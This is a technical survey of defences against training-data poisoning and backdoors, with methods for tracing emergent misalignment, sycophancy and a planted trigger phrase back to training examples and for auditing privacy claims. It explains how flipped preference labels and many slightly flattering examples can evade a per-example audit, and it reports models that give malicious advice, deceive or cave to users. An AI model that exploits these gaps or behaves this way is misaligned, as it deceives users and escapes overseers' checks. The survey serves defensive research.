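Private training limits the effect of any one example, however much later steps magnify it. It also limits, less strictly, the combined effect of several examples. This makes it useful against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data. A poisoning certificate is a proof that changing up to a stated number of training examples cannot change a stated behaviour. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) traces this use of private training to Ma and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to certify a private model's overall accuracy.

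### From one example to ten

Suppose that models trained without a certain example give a harmful answer with probability p. By the definition of differential privacy, adding the example raises this to at most e^ε p + δ. Adding a second example applies the same limit again. For k examples, Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, give the standard result, which limits the probability to

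e^(kε) p + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) δ.

The 100-step run from earlier sections has noise of 10 times the clipping norm and an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 0.00001. For a group of four examples, the second term is already about 80, which makes the bound useless because no probability can exceed 1.

We can get a better bound by recalculating the privacy loss from the noise. If ten examples have gradients at the clipping norm that all point the same way, they shift the sum by ten times the clipping norm, which affects the privacy loss as much as cutting the noise to a tenth. The Rényi total depends on the square of the shift, so it rises from 0.5α to 50α, and ε rises from 5.3 to about 98.

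Since the whole run is equivalent to one step with noise equal to the clipping norm, we can also calculate the highest probability that the harmful answer could reach. For a group of k examples it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probability without the group is 1%, the limits are:

| Examples in the group | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Highest possible probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
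| 1 | 5.3 | 9% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 37% |
| 3 | 18.9 | 75% |
| 5 | 36.5 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 98 | Almost 100% |

The guarantee is therefore of little use for groups of more than about three examples.

### Behaviour spread over harmless examples

We can't get a group's privacy loss by adding up the individual totals in a ledger. Ten examples at the clipping norm have individual totals of 0.5α each, which add up to 5α, or an ε of about 20. This sum is correct only if their gradients are at right angles. If the gradients all point the same way, the group's total is 50α, and if half of them cancel the other half, it is zero. A ledger that records only gradient lengths would have the same entries in all three cases.

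Suppose a model learns to flatter users from 100 examples, each only slightly flattering. If each example's gradient is a tenth of the clipping norm at every step, each example has an ε of about 0.5 and looks harmless. But if the gradients all point the same way, their sum is again ten times the clipping norm, and the group's ε is 98. An auditor who ignored every example with a small ε would miss the whole group.

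Ten times as much noise would bring the group's ε back to 5.3 but would also make the model much less accurate. A group ten times as large would then have an ε of 98 again. No useful guarantee can cover groups of every size, because models learn mostly from patterns that many examples share.

### Altered labels

An attacker may also change an example already in the dataset, for instance by giving it a wrong label. Like any replacement, this can shift the sum of gradients by up to twice the clipping norm, so ε in the 100-step run is 11.6 instead of 5.3. Pradhan and colleagues point out that most privacy software reports the figure for adding or removing an example, so developers who want to protect labels may overestimate the protection.

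They tested this by fine-tuning the last layer of an image model on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They ran the training 2,500 times, half with a certain image and half with a replacement, such as the same image with a wrong label. They then calculated a lower limit on the true ε from how well an attacker could tell the two kinds of model apart. This limit was higher than the ε for adding or removing an example when each batch contained a large share of the data, but it stayed consistent with the ε for replacing one.

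For a small network trained from scratch on shopping records, however, altered inputs and labels did not exceed the add-or-remove figure, although gradients that the researchers constructed directly did. The add-or-remove figure is therefore not always too low in practice, but it is not a guaranteed bound on the effect of changing a label.

#### Flipped preferences

Pradhan and colleagues did not test preference data, but the mathematics suggests that it is especially vulnerable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, each with a label for the answer that people preferred. Let m measure how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. The loss is −ln s(βm), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant. The gradients with the correct and the flipped label are

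−β s(−βm) ∇m and β s(βm) ∇m.

The gradients for the original and flipped labels always point in opposite directions. At the start of training m is zero, so the two gradients are equally long, and flipping the label shifts the sum by twice as much as removing the pair. If both gradients reach the clipping norm, five flipped labels can shift the sum as much as ten added examples, which again gives an ε of 98.

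The difference grows once the model has learned the preference. The gradient for the correct label is then close to zero, so removing the pair at that step would change almost nothing, but the gradient for the flipped label is near its maximum length. A low individual total for a preference pair is therefore not evidence that flipping its label would have been harmless.

### Certificates from privacy accounting

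A backdoor attack combines altered training data with a trigger, such as a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image when using the model. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues (2026) prove limits on such attacks for models trained with DP-SGD. They train many models on the same data and take a majority vote on each prediction.

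Their method uses the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. This is the "dual" description of privacy. The "primal" description gives the error rates of the best possible test for telling two datasets apart. Both contain the same information, but profiles are easier to combine numerically when the steps differ.

Suppose a share p₁ of the models votes for the winning label and a share p₂ for the runner-up. By the definition of differential privacy, the winner keeps a share of at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) after the attack. The same argument limits how far the runner-up's share can rise above p₂. If 90% of the models predict "cat" and the attack has an ε of 0.5 with negligible δ, at least 54.6% will still predict "cat". For each label, Saxena and colleagues choose the ε on the profile that gives the best limit.

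For backdoors, the defense also adds Gaussian noise to the test image, which counts as one more private step. The composition rule then bounds the combined effect of the altered training data and the trigger.

They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, pretrained on other images. At their settings, training is close to a simple Gaussian step, so we can roughly calculate what the certificate covers. After eight passes through CIFAR-10, it covers about 48 additions or removals of training examples for a label that 99% of the models predict, and about 26 for one that 90% predict. Changing a training example's label counts as one removal and one addition, so the certificate covers about 24 and 13 such changes. If the attacker can also move the test image by one standard deviation of the noise, the certificate covers about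 44 additions or removals instead of 48, provided that 99% of the models still agree.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to any single model, which might be among the 1% that disagree. Clipping and noise also lower accuracy, which Saxena and colleagues consider a general drawback of certified robustness.

They also corrected an error in a 2023 certificate by Liu and colleagues, which treated a group of examples as if it could move the sum of gradients no further than one example can. In the corrected version, a group of r examples divides the effective noise by r, as in the calculation for ten examples above.

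### Adding noise to the data

Rose and Oprea add the noise to the training data instead of the gradients. They train each model on a small random sample of the dataset (bagging), with noise added to the images and sometimes the labels. The models' votes determine the final prediction. Because the proof concerns only the data that goes into training, it works for any training algorithm and does not add up privacy losses over steps.

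The attacker can replace up to a fixed number of examples but not insert or delete any. Separate limits restrict how much the attacker can change each image, label and test image. Rose and Oprea measure the effect with f-divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ and are closely related to the Rényi divergence.

Suppose each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a set of 10,000, and an attacker has altered 100 of the 10,000. About 63% of the models see at least one altered example, so without noise the attacker might control 63% of the votes and win. If each alteration is twice the standard deviation of the added noise, many altered images are hard to tell from the originals. The formula then shows that any label's share of the vote can change by at most about 48 percentage points, so a prediction is safe if more than 98% of the models agree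 on it.

The advantage disappears quickly if the attacker can make larger changes. On MNIST, limiting changes to length 1 (the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values) gave much stronger certificates than allowing unlimited changes, but a limit of 2 gave nearly the same certificates as no limit.

In the backdoor tests, Rose and Oprea used a version of MNIST with only two digits and allowed changes of length 1 to training and test images. With 2% of the training set altered, their method still certified over 45% of predictions as correct and unchanged. An earlier method that added noise without bagging certified none with 0.5% altered. Against attackers who could also change labels, certificates extended to 3.5% of the training set.

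These guarantees required 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Small samples and added noise also make each model less accurate. Adding noise to the labels was particularly damaging, and it improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes.

### Tracking every reachable model

The certificates described so far depend on randomness. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a set of parameters that contains every model an attacker could produce. It fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and the settings, so it works when training adds no noise and the privacy loss would be infinite.

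In the simplest version, the set is an interval for each parameter. The intervals start with zero width, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each example's gradient could have anywhere in the current intervals.
2. For each parameter, find the lowest and highest average gradient that the attacker could produce by changing up to n examples in the batch.
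3. Subtract the highest average from the bottom of the parameter's interval and the lowest from the top, after multiplying both by the learning rate.

After training, the program calculates the range of possible scores for each label on a test input. If the predicted label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no permitted change to the data can alter the prediction.

The method covers removing examples, replacing them, or changing their inputs and labels by limited amounts. Replacement requires clipping, as in DP-SGD. Removal gives the tightest intervals and is the most relevant to attribution. A certificate for removal proves that a prediction did not depend on any group of up to n examples.

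The main weakness is that intervals can only grow. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, with a curvature of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, two runs that start a distance d apart are only 0.001d apart after ten steps. But the interval method treats a parameter and its gradient as independent. A parameter interval of width d gives a gradient interval of width 5d, so the step widens the parameter interval to 1.5d. After ten steps its width is 58d.

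Exact optimisation avoids much of this problem but takes far longer. For a model with 10 parameters trained on 128 examples, with one flipped label, the intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took 2 seconds to compute. The exact method reduced the width to 15.3 and took 54 minutes.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore used intervals for larger tests, where training usually took less than twice as long as normal. In one test, they fine-tuned the last layer of a small network to recognise an additional eye disease in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 images, half of them showing the new disease. Certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 images per batch could have wrong labels. If the attacker can choose which batch the mislabelled images go into, the certificate covers only about 600 in the whole dataset, because they could all be in the same batch.

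If no clipping is needed, the method itself does not reduce accuracy, but useful certificates often require large batches or short training. A voting method with 3,000 models gave stronger certificates for flipped labels on MNIST but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time, so a change to an early token can affect all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify generated text by voting, without privacy accounting. They split the fine-tuning data into separate shards and train one model on each. An altered example can affect only the model trained on its shard, and at worst it gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

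They certify two properties. An answer is stable if the attacker can't change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with 9 votes for "cannot", 8 for "won't" and 3 for "shouldn't". An attacker could replace "cannot" with "won't" by changing one vote, but would have to change seven to make the harmful word "sure" win. Validity can therefore be much easier to guarantee than stability.

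#### Tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to choose among 150 software tools, each on its own 100 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would need to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the copies' vote select another tool. That is close to the maximum possible with 500 models, so nearly all of them must have agreed. Some of this agreement may come from the original model, which all the copies share and which is assumed to be clean in the certificate.

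The vote selected the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Ghitu and Wicker do not compare this with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by dividing the data is unknown. Running all 500 models one after another on one GPU took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

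#### Preference training

For preference training, they used DPO on human ratings of helpful and harmless answers, with 20 shards and models of one to four billion parameters. The certificates were much weaker:

| Altered preference pairs | Stable tokens on average | Tokens before a harmful text could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 to 8.3 | 20.5 to 25.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 to 4.5 | 18.5 to 21.8 |
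| 9 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8.2 to 9.2 |

The stability figures are for the best of three voting methods. With 20 models, no vote can certify stability against more than nine altered pairs, however large the dataset is. A flipped preference changes only one pair, so these certificates cover it without the doubling that affects privacy bounds.

Ghitu and Wicker certify longer texts, of at least 21 tokens with nine altered pairs, by considering 100 prompts together. An attacker who wants to change many answers has to spread the altered pairs among the models that matter for each answer. The guarantee limits how many of the 100 answers can change, but it does not protect any particular answer.

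Voting also helped against attacks far larger than the certificates cover. When the researchers altered 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen topic, such as Tesla, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 5.7% of the time when the models voted. This result holds only for the attack they tried.

The table compares what the certificates cover. The figures come from different tasks and attacks, so they are not a ranking.

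| Certificate | Permitted changes | Model | Altered examples | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saxena and colleagues | Additions, removals and a trigger | ResNet-18 | About 44 at 99% agreement | Noise and many training runs |
| Rose and Oprea | Limited replacements and a trigger | Two-digit MNIST classifiers | 2% of the dataset, with over 45% certified accuracy | Noise and thousands of models |
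| Sosnin and colleagues | Wrong labels | Last layer of a small network | About 600 per batch | Large batches |
| Ghitu and Wicker, tool calls | Any changes | OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Median of about 249 | 500 models per request |
| Ghitu and Wicker, preferences | Any changes | 1 to 4 billion parameters | At most 9 | 20 models per request |

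## Tracing misaligned behaviour to fine-tuning examples, 2023 to 2026

A poisoning certificate limits what altered examples could do to a model, but an auditor often has a model that already flatters, deceives or endangers its users and wants to know which examples taught it to. Most studies of this question use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, didn't have this effect.

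One explanation is that the model already learned something like a villain's persona in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces such personas to stories about villains and domination in an open text collection, which stands in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. A ledger of the fine-tuning run would not include those stories, so it could only show which fine-tuning examples strengthened the persona.

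### How three studies score examples

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues first scaled influence functions to large language models using EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the inverse Hessian practical to compute. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that Anthropic used attribution in 2025 to find that certain datasets had caused its model Claude to repeat details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI as if they were real.

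An influence score for a single query can reflect its incidental details. In one example from Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a misaligned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentions identity checks and privacy. Influence functions linked this answer to training data on legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the query's loss with a measure of the trait itself. They take a direction v in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for a text) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". With the sign chosen so that positive scores strengthen the trait, the score of a training example z is

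−∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*, z),

where a(q) stands for the activations on the query. They compare this with two methods that need no gradients. The vector filter is just v · a(z). The projection difference subtracts the same quantity for the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the Hessian.

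Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use EK-FAC or the cosine between the two gradients. Their query contrasts good answers with bad ones. For each test question they sample ten answers from the misaligned model, and another model rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 9. If sᵢ is the rating of answer i and s̄ the average for that question, the query's loss is in effect

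Σ (s̄ − sᵢ) ℓ(w, answer i).

Suppose a harmful answer is rated 1 and another answer is rated 9, so their weights are 4 and −4. A training example that lowers the loss on both by 0.01 scores 0, so it gets no credit for teaching the model to give advice in general. An example that lowers the loss by 0.01 on only the harmful answer scores 0.04.

Reddy and colleagues built SimpleLoRIF, which compresses each gradient and uses only the last four blocks of the network. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

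| Study | Models | Fine-tuning data | Model that supplies the gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | Four sets, each half normal and half harmful or wrong | The fine-tuned model |
| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B and ten others | 5,900 pieces of bad advice on cars, careers or education | The last checkpoint |
| Reddy and colleagues, code | Qwen 32B, Mistral 24B | 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs | The fine-tuned model |
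| Reddy and colleagues, instructions | Four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset | A separate 0.6-billion-parameter model |

None of these studies keeps a record for each training step or uses privacy accounting, including its composition theorems and per-step credits. Each gradient score describes a single version of a model.

### Removing examples and retraining

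Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained OLMo 12 times for each choice, with different seeds and data orders. They compared their scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text:

| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
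| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Attribution clearly beat the classifier here, but a developer who removed the most influential 20% of the examples would still have a badly misaligned model. Training on only the least influential 20% also produced misalignment.

All the advice in this test was bad, so a harm classifier had little basis for choosing between examples. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and removing the examples it flagged reduced misalignment almost as much as removing those chosen by EK-FAC attribution. EK-FAC separated good from bad less accurately, but it evidently chose the bad examples that contributed most to misalignment.

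The most influential advice tended to be blunt and obviously wrong. One such answer tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post at random on social media. A typical answer with a low influence score recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But influence scores predicted the effect of training better than ratings for wrongness and overconfidence did.

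Kowal and colleagues also found that small subsets can have large effects. Qwen's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code mixture and about 10 after training on a subset chosen by influence, according to a summary of *Concept Influence*. Their new method did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

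On real conversations, the vector filter worked best, though it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public dataset of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

#### Filtering a million instructions

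Reddy and colleagues tested whether attribution can find data that weakens a model's safety without looking harmful. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and called the result SafeTulu. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request:

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Language model's choice removed | SafeTulu |
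| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

An attack spread over several turns of conversation also succeeded least often against SafeTulu, though the margins were smaller. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative reduction in the first row, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points.

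The comparison somewhat disadvantages the language model used as a judge. On the small Llama model, the judge did best when it removed only 10% of the data, which gave a rate of 35.0%. The best gradient result was still lower, at 30.3%, but removing 40% by gradient similarity raised the rate to 39.0%. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from two sets of safety data, including a refusal to help with illegal material. A high score therefore does not prove that a particular example did harm.

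#### When filtering fails

*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for most behaviours, none of the filtering methods tested beat removing data at random. The methods were language-model judges, probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) and gradient methods including EK-FAC. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. On a mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, the language-model judge did best and a probe came second.

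They also found that training on a narrow part of the data could reproduce most general assistant-like behaviours, which may explain the failures. If the remaining documents can also teach a behaviour, removing some of its sources has no effect, as with the duplicated document discussed earlier. A retraining test therefore can't show whether the score was wrong or the remaining documents taught the behaviour instead.

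### Do models agree on the influential examples?

All 11 models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned on the same data, but not because of the same examples. The rank correlation between two models' scores for the examples was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Two runs of one model with different seeds gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so the disagreement between models is not just noise. Filtering with another model's scores usually helped, but less than filtering with the model's own. Belonging to the same model family made no clear difference.

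In the insecure-code test, Reddy and colleagues measured how often a random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one, which would be 50% of the time by chance. With Mistral's gradients, the insecure program scored higher 86.5% of the time for Mistral's own harmful answers and 83.2% for Qwen's. With Qwen's gradients, the figures were 60.4% for Qwen's own answers and 24.7% for Mistral's, so in the latter case the secure program usually scored higher.

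SafeTulu transferred much better. Gradients from one small Qwen model improved the safety of three model families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that insecure code leads to general malice less directly than ordinary instructions lead to weaker refusals, and that the first link is therefore more specific to one model. An auditor shouldn't assume that a ledger from one model explains another model trained on the same data.

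### A ledger for the career-advice run

Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 examples, using each once in batches of 16, which takes 369 steps. With a separate query for each of their 44 test questions, a ledger would contain 259,600 credits, one for each example and question, and take up about 1 MB. Each query compares harmful answers with good ones, so a positive credit would mean the example made the harmful answers more likely relative to the good ones.

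Unlike scores from the last checkpoint, the ledger could show how the model learned the behaviour over time. Measuring the query's loss at each step would be enough to show when the model began to favour harmful answers. The credits would also show how much each of the 16 examples in a batch contributed.

The order of the examples would probably have a large effect on how much credit each one gets. In separate runs, training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples, or 19 steps) produced roughly the full rate of misalignment. If the full run learned equally fast, most of the credit would go to whichever examples came first. Later examples might get negative credit, since training on more data lowered the misalignment rate somewhat. The learning rate matters too. It rose for 10 steps and then fell steadily to zero, so at step 333 it was a tenth of its peak.

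A developer could separate the effect of an example's content from the effect of its position by comparing its credits across the three data orders that Paulo and colleagues used. If the credit is high in all three, the example's content probably contributes strongly to the behaviour. If it is high only when the example comes early, many other examples may have the same effect in that position.

#### The query problem

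The main difficulty is that a ledger's query must be chosen before training. Paulo and colleagues took their query answers from the misaligned model, which exists only after training. A developer could train once to get the answers, then repeat the run with the same seed and data order while recording credits. Repeating the run is feasible for 369 steps but not for a large run. Using stock examples of unsafe answers as the query, like those behind SafeTulu, avoids the extra run. Answers from another misaligned model are a risky substitute, given the 24.7% above.

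Ten answers to each of 44 questions make 440 query texts, while a training batch has only 16 texts, so adding all the queries to every batch would make the run about 28 times larger. *DAiSy* combines the queries into one gradient and updates it every 200 steps. That would take much less computation, but a run this short would get only one update after the start. A smaller query set is a better solution. Paulo and colleagues found that ranking the examples with 22 of the questions worked almost as well as using all 44.

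Even with good queries, credits from early training steps may fail to distinguish insecure code from secure code. Mistral's gradients ranked insecure programs above secure ones only 43.1% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 86.5% afterwards. All these studies use single versions of a model, so they can't show when the difference appears.

### Behaviours that nobody thought to query

A query for one kind of harm may also find some of the examples that contribute to others. In the tests of Paulo and colleagues, queries about the model's worldview also found examples that affected its answers on safety, and queries about safety found examples that affected its worldview. But the behaviours tested were all forms of one general misalignment. Reddy and colleagues didn't test specific behaviours such as sycophancy.

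Another approach is to look for changes in the model without naming a behaviour first. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter toy language model to turn hostile whenever a certain tag appeared. They then used crosscoders, which learn a common set of internal features for different versions of a model, to find features that arose only from this training. Ranking the training data by its influence on those features recovered the responsible examples with an average precision of about 0.95 out of 1, although the method used no information about the tag or the hostile replies.

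Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies a related idea to a realistic model, OLMo 2 7B. Preference training had made the model comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse, and the study traced this change to particular preference pairs. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretability tools to characterise what the data teaches, which could help a developer choose queries. A ledger would still lack credits for any behaviour discovered after training, unless the developer had kept checkpoints or compressed gradients.

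### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Goodfire's method fails when no small group of examples is responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, preference training with DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Only 11 conversations in the data, or 0.004%, contained a factual correction by a user, and none showed the model giving in.

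The sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on this half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

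This fits the DPO gradient given earlier, which depends on the difference between the two answers in a pair. A pair's credit is high if that difference points towards sycophancy, even if neither answer is sycophantic. Each pair's credit may still be tiny, as with the 100 slightly flattering examples in the previous section.

Blank and colleagues compared the activations for each of the 260,000 pairs with the overall change in the model and removed up to 60,000 of the closest matches. Sycophancy hardly fell. In the method's original test, removing 30,000 pairs had eliminated 63% of the harmful compliance. Any random sample of 75,000 pairs from the half written by the two Qwen models was enough to produce the full effect, so no small set of pairs was responsible for it. Adding up the credit assigned to pairs from each source might still identify the Qwen pairs as a group, but nobody has tried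 this.

### When the model writes its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, called rollouts, and trains on them according to a reward. GRPO, a common method, generates several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

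Each answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers. Suppose that one of four answers earns a reward of 8 and the others earn nothing. Its advantage is about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Without the rewarded answer, the other three would all have the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and none of them would change the model. The actual step still divides into four separate gradients, but removing one answer also changes the gradients of the others.

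Removing an answer from training also changes what the model writes later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that replaying the recorded later rollouts without the answer is therefore a different counterfactual from letting the changed model generate new ones, though the two are the same for a fixed dataset. The earliest framework, *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), avoids the problem by applying TracIn only within one round of training, where the rollouts are fixed.

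Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow the effect across rounds. Let Δ be the difference that removing an answer makes to the parameters, and Δ₀ its value at the start of the current round. Each step changes it to

(I − ηH)Δ − η Σ ∇ℓ(x) (∇ln P(x) · Δ₀), with the sum over the rollouts x in the batch.

The first part is the propagation rule of Hara and colleagues. In the second part, P(x) is the probability that the model generates x, so the product in brackets measures how much the removal changes that probability.

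They tested the scores on two simulated robots by retraining on subsets of the data and generating new rollouts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual results:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| First part only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both parts | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking later updates helped, though the correlations are still low. Including the effect on later rollouts made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds, so the effect had little time to build up. In a simulated moon landing, some examples seemed harmful within their own round but helped in the long run. Filtering with the first part of the formula also made GPT-Neo 2.7B learn to avoid toxic answers more than three times as fast as it did with standard training.

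#### A planted behaviour

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports the closest thing to a per-step training record for a known behaviour. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward. In a similar earlier run, removing the rewarded answers and retraining had weakened the behaviour, while removing random answers had no effect, which indicates that the rewarded answers were a real cause of the behaviour.

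Nautiyal saved one compressed gradient per step and also tested separate gradients for individual answers. The control ignored direction and ranked by gradient length alone:

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test prompts that triggered the behaviour | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Precision for steps, by direction (chance: 0.09) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Precision for steps, by length | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
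| Ranking of answers, by direction (chance: 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ranking of answers, by length | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Per-step gradients could separate steps that changed the model from those that didn't, but couldn't identify the rewarded answers, because every answer in a step shared one gradient. The gradient's length worked about as well as its direction, because GRPO learns only from groups whose answers receive different rewards, and the bonus created those differences. Gradients for individual answers gave inconsistent results. The score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when the same seed-1 model generated new answers.

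The wording of the query also mattered. With all three seeds, the gradient for the planted word matched a query taken from the model's own replies. When Nautiyal instead put the word at the start of a reply, the match was close to zero or negative. The signal came only from the word's few tokens and was hard to detect in the gradient of a whole answer, so it may be better to keep credits for parts of answers.

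For the test of individual answers, Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint, because the training logs recorded the original rollouts only as hashes, short codes that identify a text but can't reproduce it. A developer who wants a ledger for reinforcement learning therefore has to save the rollouts or calculate their credits during the run.

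## Checking and disclosing a training record, 2021 to 2026

Developers keep their own training records and may have reasons to report lower privacy losses or more flattering credits than the true ones. An outside auditor therefore needs ways to test the reported totals and check that the recorded training took place. Even when a record is correct, the developer has to decide who may see it, because its entries describe other people's data.

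### Testing a claimed privacy total

A composition theorem gives an upper limit on ε, but only if the program clips gradients and adds noise exactly as the theorem assumes. Auditors can look for errors by attacking the training algorithm and calculating a lower limit on ε from how well the attack works. If the lower limit is above the claimed ε, the claim is wrong. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

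1. Choose a test example (a canary) that should be easy to detect.
2. Flip a coin, and train a model with the canary on heads or without it on tails.
3. Calculate a score for how strongly the model suggests that the canary was in the data.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and guess "present" whenever the score is above a threshold.
5. Count the wrong guesses of each kind, allow for chance, and convert the error rates into a lower limit on ε.

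*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the conversion from the definition of differential privacy:

ε ≥ ln[(detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate].

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models, half of them with the canary. The auditor detects it in 150 of those 500 and raises 5 false alarms on the other 500. The raw rates are 30% and 1%, which would give an ε of at least 3.4. Allowing for chance, the detection rate could be as low as 26% and the false-alarm rate as high as 2.3%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 2.4. This refutes a claim of ε = 2 but does not confirm or refute a claim of ε = 4.

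The number of runs also limits how large an ε the audit can establish. Even an auditor who guessed correctly in all 1,000 runs could not establish an ε above about 4.9.

#### One run instead of hundreds

Training a large model 1,000 times for an audit is too expensive. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) get all the guesses from a single run. They prepare many canaries, flip a coin for each and train once on those that came up heads. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

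If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the ceiling given earlier for a guesser who starts at 50%. Steinke and colleagues proved that the guesses together can do no better than independent guesses that are each right with this probability. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 right can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 1.6.

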